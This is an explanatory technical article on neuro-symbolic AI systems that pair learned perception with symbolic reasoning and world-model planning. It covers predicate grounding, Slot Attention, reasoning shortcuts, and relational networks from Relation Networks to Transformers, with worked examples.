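# AI systems that combine learned perception with structured reasoning and test plans in imagination

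## What the approach combines and what it promises

AI systems that combine learned perception with structured reasoning divide the work between two parts. A neural network turns raw observations, such as camera images, into a description of the objects present and how they are related. A second part reasons about that description using logic, graph computation, simulation or search. Many of these systems also contain a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and they use it to test actions before taking any of them. Some researchers who build these systems hope that this approach will make learned systems more predictable and safer as well as more capable.

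### Entities, predicates and the part that has to be learned

An entity is anything the system represents separately, such as a door or a robot arm, and its type is the kind of thing it is. MiniGrid, a software package of small grid worlds for testing AI systems, is a simple example. *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) states that each tile holds at most one object, and that every object has one of eight types (wall, floor, lava, door, key, ball, box, goal) and one of six colours. Type and colour affect how objects interact. For example, a key unlocks a door of its own colour.

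A predicate is a statement form that is true or false of entities. The predicate in open(door) takes one argument, while the one in left_of(cube, ball) takes two and so expresses a relation. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), which uses pretrained vision-language models to obtain predicates for robots, defines a predicate as a name, an ordered list of typed arguments, and a classifier, which is a function that takes the current state and particular objects and returns true or false. The classifier is the learned part. Naming a predicate "open" is much easier than finding a function that returns true for pictures of open doors and false for pictures of closed ones, even in poor light and from odd angles. The learned link between a symbol and the observations in which it is true is called the symbol's grounding. The truth values of all the predicates for all the entities present form a symbolic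 state.

Once a system has such a state, it can apply rules to derive further facts from it. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) calls this relational reasoning, in which a system manipulates entities and relations using rules for how they combine.

Neural networks and symbolic programs have nearly opposite weaknesses. A network can learn to recognise lava from examples, without anyone defining it in pixel values. But it usually summarises what it sees in a latent state, a vector of numbers whose components have no assigned meaning. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* that models built on such vectors are hard to inspect, adapt and plan in safely. A symbolic rule such as "if the next cell is a wall, the agent stays where it is" applies in every cell of every grid, including new ones, and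 a person can read and change it. But it can't be applied directly to a raw image, and somebody has to write it. If they forget a case, the program will go on applying the rules it has. Neuro-symbolic systems use both a network and symbols with defined meanings in learning or inference, in an attempt to combine the network's ability to learn from examples with the generality and readability of symbolic rules.

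### Reacting and planning

The vocabulary for action comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, takes an action that changes the state of the world, then receives a new observation. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sharply distinguishes the observation from the state, which is the complete description of what is happening and which no agent inside the world can access directly. A symbolic or latent state inside a machine is therefore an estimate that can be wrong.

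A reward is a number that measures how well things are going, and a policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton defines the agent's task as maximising the average reward per time step over the long run.

A system that has only a policy reacts to each situation with an action, without making any prediction first. The policy may be a trained network or a few rules written as sentences. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives six such rules for MiniGrid, including that the agent should move towards a goal in view and should not step forward when lava is in front of it. These rules are entirely symbolic but involve no planning.

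A planning system runs candidate actions through its world model before it acts. The sequence of states that the model predicts for a sequence of actions is a rollout, and the number of steps it reaches ahead is its horizon. The planner searches for the actions whose predicted results score best and picks a sequence to carry out. The literature usually calls this "imagination", which means only evaluating the model without acting. Planning takes time, so a system may well plan in some cases and act directly in others. LeCun (2022) proposed an agent with a "Mode 1", in which a policy computes the action directly from the perceived state, and a "Mode 2", which VentureBeat describes as slower and more involved because it uses the world model.

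### Two rooms, a button and some lava

Andreoni and colleagues tested their system on Two Rooms, a game small enough to follow from start to finish. It is a grid of 9 by 15 cells with walls around the edge, and an inner wall with a single door cell splits it into two rooms. The agent moves one cell north, east, south or west at each step. The door starts closed, opens one step after the agent stands on a button, and then stays open. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal in the far room, when it steps on lava, or after 40 actions. In the hard version, the inner wall, the lava and all the objects change position between episodes.

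Suppose the agent starts in row 3, column 5, and the button is two cells west, in column 3. Lava is directly south of the button. The inner wall runs down column 8, with the door in row 5, and the goal is in row 5, column 12.

In the first step, perception, a neural network called the encoder receives the image and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of six concepts (agent, goal, wall, lava, button, door) in each of the 135 cells. These 810 numbers are the symbolic state, and each has a plain meaning. For example, the number for lava should be close to 1 in row 4, column 3 and close to 0 in row 4, column 4.

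The researchers wrote this system's world model by hand as a short list of rules. The agent moves to the next cell unless a wall or the closed door is there. The door stays closed until the agent has stood on the button. Walls, lava, goal and button never move. Given the first state and the action "west", the rules predict a second state with the agent one cell further west. Another "west" puts it on the button, and one step later the predicted state contains no closed door.

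The planner then searches for a sequence of moves. Four possible moves at each of 40 steps give about 10^24 sequences, too many to try, so it starts from several random plans. Each plan gives every move at every step a degree of truth. The planner adjusts these numbers little by little to make the statement "the agent is eventually at the goal" closer to true at the end of the rollout. A plan that heads straight for the goal scores badly because the predicted agent gets stuck at the door. One of the shortest successful plans has 13 moves: two west, three east, two south and six east.

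The first two of those moves lead away from the goal, so a reflex that always moves towards the goal would never produce them. A better reflex, "if the door is closed, go to the button; otherwise go to the goal", would produce them, which means the game does not prove that planning is necessary. Planning saves the work of writing or training that strategy, because the strategy follows from the rule about the door.

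Finally, the system carries out its 13 moves without looking at another image. It can do this because the game has no randomness and the rules are complete, but a mistake in reading the first image goes uncorrected. If the encoder misses the lava south of the button, the model predicts that a route straight across that cell also reaches the goal in 13 moves, when in the actual game that route ends on the lava.

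Keeping the rules separate from the perception helps when the game changes. Andreoni and colleagues built a variant in which, once the agent has pressed the button, the door opens and closes at every step and crushes an agent standing in it. After they replaced the transition rules and left the encoder unchanged, their system solved 94.9% of the test instances. LeWorldModel, a purely neural world model used for comparison, solved 7.2%, even though it received a fresh image every five actions. Part of this gap should be discounted because their system was given the new rules explicitly, while LeWorldModel had been trained only on the old door.

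The same caution applies to their measurements of prediction. On single images, a simple readout from LeWorldModel's latent state located the objects as accurately as the symbolic system did. But for the agent and the door, the things that change, LeWorldModel's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that is 1 when nothing is missed or falsely reported) fell from 1.00 to 0.86 over 40 predicted steps, and to 0.57 when it had trained on 50 episodes instead of 3,200. The symbolic system stayed at 1.00, or 0.98 with the small training set. Its rules were exactly right by construction, so its predictions were correct whenever the first state was, but few settings outside games come with complete rules.

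### An old idea

The approach has roots in psychology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head, tries out alternatives on it, and so reacts in a "fuller, safer, and more competent manner". He added that any such model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches over symbolic states, contributed the use of operators to describe when each action is possible and which facts it changes. *From Pixels to Predicates* still learns operators in that style. Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 learned its world model from experience. In a maze of 6 by 9 cells, a Dyna system that made 100 simulated moves for every real one had generally found the best path by its fourth trip, much sooner than a system that learned from real moves alone. However,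 Dyna planned only to improve its policy, and when it acted, "no planning intervenes between perception and action" (*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*).

### What proponents hope for

DeepMind's *Agents that imagine and plan* (Pascanu, Weber and colleagues, 2017) opens its case with a household example. A person about to set a glass on the edge of a table pauses, considers whether it might fall, and moves it. To behave as sensibly, the paper argues, algorithms "must have the capability to 'imagine' and reason about the future". Internal models had worked very well in programs such as AlphaGo because the board game Go is "perfect", with clear rules and predictable outcomes, but the real world has neither. The paper's imagination-augmented agents learn how to interpret the rollouts of an imperfect model. They needed less experience than agents without imagination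 and did considerably better on two games, one of which was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck there for good. Although the glass example suggests safety, the experiments measured how well the agents played.

AMI Labs, the company that Yann LeCun founded after leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025, aims to build AI systems that are "controllable and safe". Its first funding round was a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The systems are intended to use world models to predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". These models predict latent states in a learned representation space, which makes guardrails harder to write. A guardrail against lava is easy to write when the state contains a number that means lava, as in Two Rooms. When the state is a vector without assigned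 meanings, somebody first has to find out which patterns in it correspond to the danger. LeCun's earlier proposal called for guardrail terms in the agent's cost function but, as *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out, did not specify them.

These hopes combine three separate claims. The simplest is that such systems perform better, meaning that they solve more tasks or learn them from less experience. DeepMind's game results and the success rates in Two Rooms are evidence for this claim.

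Another is that their behaviour is more predictable, so a person who knows the rules and the goal can tell in advance what the system will do. This is partly true in Two Rooms. A person can foresee that a successful agent will press the button before it goes through the door. Its route is harder to predict, because many routes reach the goal within 40 steps and the search starts from random plans and adds noise as it runs.

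The most important claim for safety, that planning leads to fewer harmful actions, does not follow from the other two. Andreoni and colleagues note that any plan their system finds is automatically safe, because lava ends the episode before the agent can reach the goal. This safety comes from a feature of the game. If the agent could cross lava unharmed but damaged someone else's property by doing so, a planner with the same goal formula would treat lava like any other floor. The success rate would stay the same or rise, since more routes would be open, and the behaviour would be no harder to predict. To rule out the damage, the researchers would have to add a specification (a formal statement of what must or must never happen) that the agent is never on lava. The planner could then reject every imagined plan that breaks it, but only where the encoder had detected the lava.

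## Turning images into objects and facts

To use the predicate open(door), a system has to find the door in the image and then decide whether it is open. Finding entities is trivial in Two Rooms because the grid supplies them. Every cell has an address, and the encoder only fills in what the cell contains. A photo of a kitchen has no such cells. A cup may cover 300 pixels or 30,000, half of it may be behind a kettle, and nothing in the pixel values marks the boundary between the cup and the table.

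### Finding objects without labels

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a neural network component that groups the parts of an image into objects without any labels for which pixels belong together. A convolutional network, a standard kind for images, first turns the picture into N feature vectors x_1 to x_N, each of which describes one small region and its position. Slot Attention then shares these out among K vectors, the slots s_1 to s_K, ideally with one object in each. It draws the starting slots at random from a single learned distribution and then repeats four steps:

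1. Score how well each region i matches each slot j: m_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D. Here k and q are learned linear maps that bring regions and slots into the same D-dimensional space.
2. Turn each region's scores into shares with a softmax over the slots: a_ij = exp(m_ij) / Σ_l exp(m_il), where l runs over all K slots.
3. Average the regions for each slot, weighted by those shares: u_j = Σ_i a_ij v(x_i) / Σ_i a_ij, where v is another learned linear map.
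4. Feed u_j and the old slot into a small recurrent network, which returns the new slot.

The softmax separates objects by dividing each region among the slots in shares that add up to 1. If a region scores 2 with one slot and 0 with the only other slot, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. One slot can gain more of a region only if another loses some of it, and this is all researchers mean when they say that slots "compete". If the softmax ran over the regions instead, as in many other attention mechanisms, two slots could both end up representing the same red cube. *When Slots Compete* (2026) describes the procedure as a learned version of soft k-means clustering, with the slots as cluster centres.

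Locatello and colleagues ran the loop three times per image. After the first pass, slots still mixed parts of several objects, but by the second they had begun to pick out individual ones. A decoder network turned each slot separately into a picture and a mask, and the pictures were blended into one image using the masks. Training reduced the squared difference between this reconstruction and the original. This presumably favours whole objects because a slot is a small vector, which can describe one cube more easily than halves of two.

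On CLEVR6, a set of computer-rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, the resulting masks scored 98.8% on the adjusted Rand index, a measure of grouping that is 0 for random groups and 100% for perfect ones. Replacing Slot Attention with a plain network lowered the score to 60.4%. Removing the colour barely changed the score (98.5%), but on flat white shapes against a black background it was 69.4%. These scores exclude background pixels, which the method tended to spread across all the slots.

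None of these images was a photograph, so the scores measure how well the method separates rendered solids and flat shapes, and don't show how well it would separate the objects in a real kitchen. The researchers expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) starts from the same loop for its work on real scenes. Other follow-ups change the number of slots. *MetaSlot* (2025) tries to remove the need to fix K in advance, and *When Slots Compete* merges slots during training. Squared pixel error may also be a problem for planning because it gives large objects more weight. A slot that misses a small button adds little to the training error, however much the task depends on that button.

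Even a perfect slot is only a latent vector for one object. It has no name, and because the starting slots are random, the cube may be in slot 2 for one image and slot 5 for the next.

### Naming objects and checking predicates

The direct way to attach names is to have people label examples. Locatello and colleagues also trained a supervised version, in which a small classifier reads each slot and predicts the object's position, shape, material, colour and size. Neither the predictions nor the labelled objects come in a fixed order, so an algorithm pairs them. A supervised object detector learns from the same kind of data and returns a location and a type for each object it finds. It can only return types that somebody chose and labelled. The label "cup" doesn't indicate whether the cup is full or on the table, so each such fact needs its own classifier.

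Vision-language models, networks trained on both images and text, can remove the need for this labelling. *From Pixels to Predicates* uses one as the classifier for every visual predicate. The researchers send it the camera images and a list of statements such as NoObjectsOnTop(small round coffee table), and ask for "true", "false" or "unknown" with an explanation for each. They put all the statements into one query because separate queries, they note, would take much longer, though the answers would probably be more accurate. After the first image, the prompt also includes the previous image, the action taken in between and the model's previous answers. This helps the model detect changes but can also lead it to repeat an earlier mistake, so the researchers added a second prompt to catch such mistakes when labelling the training data.

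The model also proposes the predicates, more than 100 in most of the test domains. A search then keeps a few that explain the human demonstrations and make planning efficient. When two predicates mean nearly the same thing, such as NextTo and Touching, the search tends to keep the one that the vision-language model labels more reliably. The labels are still too noisy for strict logic, so the method accepts a fact as a precondition of an action if it held in at least 80% of the relevant examples.

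On a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, the system produced a correct plan in all 15 trials of a table-cleaning task and in 10 of 15 trials with a juicer. The researchers traced all five failures to misread predicates and found no errors in the learned rules. Thirty trials is a small sample, and a current vision-language model would probably misread less than the one used, Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025. Still, the failures suggest that the system's weak point is the step from image to fact.

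The system treats "unknown" as "false", and whether that is cautious depends on how the predicate is worded. If NoObjectsOnTop(table) is unknown, the planner treats it as false and clears the table before wiping it, which at worst wastes time. If the predicate is ObjectOnTop(table) instead, the same rule lets the robot wipe a table with a glass on it.

### Learning what symbols mean from outcomes

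A network can learn from how an episode ended and the rules of the domain, which are often known and take less work to provide than object labels. *Time to Reason* (2026) studies this setting with a manufacturing rule that forbids packaging until inspection is complete. The network receives sequences of images, each with a single label that records only whether the sequence obeyed the rule. Suppose there are two kinds of image, A and B, and the sequence A, B is labelled "obeyed" and B, A is labelled "violated". Then A must be inspection and B packaging, because the opposite reading gets both labels wrong. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) and *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) apply the idea to reinforcement learning, where rewards during the episode replace the label.

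Andreoni and colleagues trained the Two Rooms encoder with a few yes-or-no labels per episode, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, and no labels for individual cells. The rest of the supervision came from the rules. For example, if the agent tries to move east but stays where it is, then the next cell to the east is a wall.

An encoder can satisfy that rule in every image by never detecting an agent, since the "if" part is then never true. The researchers prevented this by letting the rule change only the encoder's predictions about walls, not those about the agent. With this and one other training aid, the encoder was almost perfectly accurate, but without them, grounding was poor. NeSy-MM, a competing system with the same rules and labels, learned only some of the concepts. So complete rules weren't enough by themselves, even in a small game.

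*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) gives a robot only triples of image, action and next image. A solver looks for a set of true-or-false variables that explains which actions were possible and what they changed, and a network then learns to determine the values of those variables from new images. A planner can use the result, but the variables have no names or stated meanings, so guardrails are as hard to write as for a latent state.

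### Right answers from the wrong meanings

A network supervised only by rules and outcomes can satisfy all of them with symbols that mean the wrong things, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

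Their driving example has two symbols, "pedestrian" and "red light". A car must stop if it sees either, and the training data record only whether it should stop. An encoder could swap the symbols, reporting "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights. Somebody might later install that encoder in an ambulance with a new rule: in an emergency, go unless there is a pedestrian.

| The image shows | The encoder reports | Car | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
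|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go (correct) | go | go |
| a pedestrian | a red light | stop (correct) | stop | **go** |
| a red light | a pedestrian | stop (correct) | go | stop |
| both | both | stop (correct) | stop | stop |

The car makes no mistakes in training or in any test of its driving, but the ambulance drives at pedestrians. The shortcut causes problems even in the car. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the car's explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would cite a red light, and that a formal proof that it "always stops for pedestrians" would be about the wrong symbol. The shortcut does no harm if nobody needs the symbols for anything except the original decision.

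The 2023 paper also gives a way to count shortcuts. Let g be the true facts, α(g) the facts that the encoder outputs, and β the decision that the rules give for a set of facts. Training cannot rule out α if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. In the car example, the encoder must label "neither" correctly, because it is the only case that leads to "go". It can label each of the other three cases as any of those three without changing the decision. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible encoders, of which 26 are wrong. More data of the same kind won't help, because the training data in this count already includes all four cases.

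Training could still avoid a wrong encoder, so Marconato and colleagues measured how often it learns one. They trained networks with three ways of combining learning and logic, and for each kept 30 networks that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of them had learned a shortcut when the task was to say whether three bits had an odd or even sum, as had between 83% and 100% when the task was to add two handwritten digits.

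Both rates fell to 0% after a single architectural change called disentanglement, which makes the network compute each symbol only from the part of the input that the symbol describes. For the digits, this means running the same network on each digit image separately. In the car example, it would remove all 26 wrong encoders, but the pedestrian and the traffic light appear in the same photo, and there is no obvious way to separate them.

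Disentanglement also fails when the training data leave out combinations. If red lights and pedestrians always appeared together, three disentangled encoders would fit the data, and one of them would never report a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues found the same failure with digits. They trained on 16 of the 100 possible pairs, chosen so that a model could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right. F1 scores were between 85% and 99% for the sums but below 1% for the digits.

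No single remedy fixed this for all three methods. Labeling some of the digits and penalizing the network for not using all its symbols raised the digit score to 88% and 99% for two methods, but only to 42% for the third. In a related experiment, networks that learned only to add scored about 0% on the digits, while those that learned to add and multiply scored at least 98%. This makes sense because a sum and a product together determine two numbers, except for their order. However, this remedy requires a second task with that property.

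The evidence from real images comes from BDD-OIA, a collection of driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts. A system that learned from driving decisions alone scored 71.4% on the decisions and 39.4% on the concepts. Shortcuts can explain only part of that gap, since a network that learned directly from concept labels reached only 60.3% on the concepts, partly because some of the labels were poor. The lack of concept labels accounts for perhaps 20 points. Adding the labels to the system's training raised its concept score to 60.5% but lowered its decision score to 68.2%, so a developer who looks only at decisions would have a reason to leave them out.

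Three papers from 2026 take different approaches to this problem. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* examines whether the rules allow exactly one assignment of meanings or several. Symmetries, such as the one between pedestrians and red lights, produce the extra assignments. Takemura and Inoue's *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* changes how the rules connect to the network. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* adds background knowledge about how concepts relate, and finds that this helps only when it resolves an ambiguity the labels leave open.

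This also suggests why the Two Rooms encoder worked so well. Its rules give every symbol a different effect: walls block movement, lava ends the episode, and the button opens the door. Andreoni and colleagues warn that weaker rules may bring shortcuts back.

### What later steps cannot recover

If two images produce the same symbolic state, every step after perception is the same for both. The system can recover a difference missing from that state only by observing the world again, not by using a better planner.

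Neither Two Rooms nor *From Pixels to Predicates* deals with hidden objects. Two Rooms shows the whole grid in every image. *From Pixels to Predicates* assumes that every relevant object is visible and that a person has listed and described each one, so a cup behind a cupboard door, or one that nobody listed, would be missing from its state.

A predicate can also be missing. Zhan, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *SCOPE* that some properties, such as whether an object can be grasped, don't show in an image, and a robot may discover them only by trying and failing. Their system adds the missing facts after failed actions. In simple scenes of a simulated household, it completed 88.2% of tasks when nothing changed unexpectedly and 87.6% when new requirements kept appearing. NESYC, an earlier system that also combines a language model with symbolic feedback, fell from 90.1% to 56.3%. Learning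 from failure is a reasonable policy when the robot can try again, as with a stuck drawer, but a poor one for hazards such as lava, where it can't.

Networks can also be overconfident. A network's probabilities are calibrated if, among the cases where it assigns a probability of 0.9, about 90% are true. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes how reasoning shortcuts damage calibration. When the data don't distinguish between two meanings, the network should remain uncertain between them, but many systems compute each symbol's probability independently and so end up certain of one.

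Suppose that the label in the car example is "stop", and the data show that there is a pedestrian or a red light but not which. If the encoder outputs independent probabilities, the closest it can get to representing this is 0.5 for each. That leaves a probability of 0.25 that neither is there, which would mean "go". Training penalises that 0.25, and the easy way to remove it is to push one of the two probabilities to 1. The resulting certainty comes from the form of the output rather than from evidence. Two proposed remedies are to train several encoders that must disagree where the data allow it (BEARS), and to use a model that can represent "one or the other" (NeSy-DM).

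Small error rates also add up. If each of the 810 numbers in a Two Rooms state were right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the whole state would be right in only 44% of images. Most of those errors would be harmless, like a phantom wall in a far corner, but some would matter.

In the earlier episode, the agent is in row 3, column 5, the button is in row 3, column 3, and the lava is directly south of the button, in row 4, column 3. Suppose that the encoder confidently swaps the button and the lava. If no agent in the training set ever touched either one, the rules would have little to distinguish them by. The planner looks for a way to the supposed button in row 4 that avoids the supposed lava in row 3. It finds a 13-move plan, the same length as the correct one, that goes south, west, west, and then through the door to the goal. In the rollout, the door opens and the agent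 reaches the goal. A specification that the agent must never be on lava holds in every imagined state, but in the game the third move puts the agent on the lava.

Every part after the encoder worked correctly here. Taking a new image after each move wouldn't help, because the same encoder would very likely make the same swap again. If the encoder had returned about 0.5 for both lava and button in both cells, the planner would at least have had numbers showing that every route to the button was risky.

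## Neural networks that compute over relations

Once perception has produced a set of objects, the system must work out how they relate, for example which cup is closest to the edge of the table or which block supports the others. Networks designed for relations apply one small learned function to every pair of objects. This avoids two problems with feeding an ordinary network one long list of object vectors. The first is that objects have no natural order. Slot Attention returns them in a random order, and ten objects have 3.6 million possible orders, each of which is a new input to an ordinary network. The second is that the network would have to learn a relation like "left of" separately for every pair of positions in the list.

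### One function for every pair

In 2017, Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, tested the simplest network of this kind, the Relation Network:

RN(O) = f( Σ_ij g(o_i, o_j, q) )

Here O is the set of objects o_1 to o_n, q is a vector that encodes a question about them, and f and g are ordinary learned networks. The network g takes two objects and the question and returns a vector. The sum runs over all n² ordered pairs, including each object paired with itself, and f turns the total into an answer. Because the terms can be added in any order, the order in which the objects are listed doesn't affect the answer.

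A small example can be worked by hand. A cube is at position 1 on a line, a ball at position 4 and a cylinder at position 6, and the task is to find which shape is furthest from the cube. In this example, g takes a pair of objects and returns three numbers, one per shape. If the first object is not the cube, all three are 0. If it is, the number for the second object's shape is 10^d, where d is the distance between the two objects.

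| Pair | Distance | Cube | Ball | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube, cube | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cube, ball | 3 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| cube, cylinder | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| the six other pairs | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The function f then picks the shape with the largest total, the cylinder. A trained g would produce different numbers, which would be much harder to interpret, but the example shows how a plain sum can carry out a comparison. The sum can also give the wrong answer, since eleven balls at distance 4 would add up to 110,000, more than the cylinder's total.

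The main test was CLEVR, a set of questions about rendered scenes like those used to test Slot Attention. One example is whether any rubber object is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. The Relation Network answered 95.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. The best earlier system trained only on the images and questions had scored 68.5%, but Santoro and colleagues' better-tuned version of it reached 76.6%, so about 19 points of the improvement came from the new design. A rival method that translated questions into small programs scored 96.9%, but it used extra training signals.

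CLEVR mixes relational questions with others, so the researchers also built Sort-of-CLEVR, which separates them. Each image contains six coloured shapes, each a square or a circle. Half of the questions are about a single shape, and the rest are about how shapes relate. An image network followed by a Relation Network scored above 94% on both halves. The same image network followed by an ordinary network matched this on the single-shape questions but reached only 63% on the relational ones. On questions about the nearest or furthest shape, it scored 52.3%, hardly better than guessing between "square" and "circle".

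In these experiments, the image network reduced each CLEVR picture to a coarse grid of feature vectors, and the Relation Network treated every grid cell as an object. Four layers each halved the width and height of a 128-by-128-pixel picture, leaving an 8-by-8 grid whose cells form 4,096 pairs. A cell might cover half a cube or a patch of floor. When Santoro and colleagues instead supplied an exact list of the solids and their properties, the score rose only to 96.4%. The network could therefore answer CLEVR's questions without identifying the individual solids, but a guardrail about a cube would be as hard to write as for any other latent state.

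### From pairs to graphs

A Relation Network gives one answer for the whole scene. A planner often needs a prediction for each object, and most pairs of objects have no effect on each other. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* therefore defines a more general design. A graph network stores a vector v_i for each entity (a node), a vector e_k for each relation (an edge that points from a sender to a receiver), and a global vector u for facts about the whole scene, such as the strength of gravity. One step has three updates:

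1. Edges: e'_k = φ_e(e_k, v_r, v_s, u), where v_s is the sender's vector and v_r the receiver's.
2. Nodes: v'_i = φ_v(ē_i, v_i, u), where ē_i is the sum of the updated edges that point to node i.
3. Global: u' = φ_u(ē, v̄, u), where ē and v̄ are the sums of all updated edges and all updated nodes.

The three φ functions are learned, and an average or a maximum can replace the sums. Researchers call the updated edges "messages" and the whole procedure "message passing". A Relation Network is the special case that has an edge between every pair of nodes and skips the node update.

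Suppose a 1 kg cup stands on a 2 kg book, and the book and a 3 kg lamp both stand on a 10 kg table. The task is to find the load on each object. Each object is a node that stores its mass and its current estimate of the load, which starts at 0. An edge runs from each object to whatever it stands on. φ_e computes each message by adding the sender's mass to the sender's load, and φ_v sets the receiver's load to the sum of its messages.

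In the first step, the cup sends 1 kg, the book 2 kg and the lamp 3 kg. The load on the book becomes 1 kg and the load on the table 5 kg, which is too low because the cup's mass has not reached the table yet. In the second step, the book sends 2 + 1 = 3 kg and the lamp again sends 3 kg, so the table gets the correct load of 6 kg. If φ_u adds up the masses, the global vector holds 16 kg, the load on the floor.

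The table needed two steps because the cup is two edges away. Without the global vector, information can move only one edge per step. Because the same functions serve every edge, they would also work for a taller pile. Each edge in a training scene also supplies an example of the relation, so four balls all connected by springs supply twelve, counting each direction. This reuse also made graph networks popular as learned physics simulators.

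### Separate weights for each type of relation

The pile needed only one type of relation. If the lamp stood next to the table instead of on it, it would add no load, so the network has to process next_to(lamp, table) differently from on(lamp, table). Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, did this with a separate weight matrix for each relation type. Their network, the R-GCN, updates the vector h_i of node i as follows:

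h'_i = σ( W_0 h_i + Σ_r Σ_j W_r h_j / c_ir )

The index r runs over the relation types, and j runs over the nodes that relation r connects to node i. W_r is the matrix for that type, W_0 is the matrix applied to the node's own vector, c_ir is a scaling constant, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. Training could make W_on pass the mass along and W_next_to block it. Each relation also gets a second matrix for its reverse direction, since standing on an object is different from supporting one.

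A common choice for c_ir is the number of neighbours, which turns the sum into an average. In the pile, the table would then receive (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 kg in the first step, and averages alone would never give the correct total.

Using a separate matrix for each relation type also takes many parameters. One general-knowledge dataset in the paper has 1,345 relation types, so with vectors of 100 numbers, each layer needs about 13 million weights, or twice that with the reverse directions. Some relations also have too few examples to train their own matrix well. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore built every W_r as a weighted mixture of a few shared matrices, so each additional type needs only a few new numbers.

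The R-GCN was the most accurate method on two of four entity classification tests. Older methods did better on the other two. On a set of molecules, for example, the R-GCN reached 73.2% accuracy, while an older method reached 80.9%. The researchers suspected that a fixed c_ir works badly for nodes with very many neighbours, and suggested calculating the weight of each message from the data.

Symbolic states fit graph networks well. A property such as open(door) goes into the door's node vector, and a relation such as on(cup, book) becomes a typed edge. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) describes graph networks as a standard choice for learning policies that should work on every problem in a planning domain, because the same network can process a state with any number of objects. The paper also describes an encoding that gives each true fact its own node, which allows predicates with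 three or more arguments.

### Attention as message passing

Weights calculated from the data are what a Transformer uses. This is the type of network behind today's large language models. It represents its input as tokens, such as pieces of text, and its self-attention layers update the vector h_i of each token:

h'_i = Σ_j w_ij W_V h_j, with w_ij = exp(W_Q h_i · W_K h_j) / Σ_l exp(W_Q h_i · W_K h_l)

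W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned matrices, and j and l run over all tokens. Joshi (2025) points out in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* that this calculation is a message-passing step on a graph that connects every token to every other. W_V h_j is the message from token j, and w_ij is its weight. *X-LogSMask* (2026) proves the same equivalence for the standard Transformer layer. Transformers run several such calculations, called attention heads, in parallel. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* interprets the heads as different types of edge.

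Suppose a token's scores with three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a graph has no edge from the second of these tokens, a designer can replace its score with minus infinity, which changes the weights to 0.88, 0 and 0.12. A graph built into an attention network therefore specifies which weights must be zero. A Transformer without a built-in graph could in principle learn to make those weights nearly zero.

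A Transformer can also take the relations as input data. To compare the two approaches in robot planning, *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) gave a graph network the facts as edges and a Transformer the same facts as additional tokens.

Transformers suit current hardware better than graph networks do, because graphics processors are very fast at multiplying full matrices but much slower at collecting messages along scattered edges. Joshi estimates that graph networks are orders of magnitude slower to train on this hardware, and describes Transformers as graph networks that are winning the "hardware lottery". A built-in graph therefore has to improve learning enough to make up for the lost speed.

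### Whether a built-in graph still helps

With enough data, a Transformer can learn much of the structure that designers used to build in. Networks for chemistry usually connect only atoms within a fixed distance of each other. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer to predict energies and forces from only the types and coordinates of the atoms and global facts such as charge. In its early layers, attention dropped off at about 6 to 12 ångströms, the range in which designers usually set the cutoff by hand. In later layers, attention reached further for isolated atoms than for tightly packed ones, which a fixed cutoff cannot do. A billion-parameter version was competitive on some measures with a physics-based graph network trained with the same data and amount of computation.

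This result depended on a very large dataset. Even the subset that Kreiman and colleagues used for their scaling experiments has 4 million examples, which few robotics projects could match. The test molecules were also new but broadly similar to those in the training data, whereas a planner may need to follow longer chains of relations than any it was trained on.

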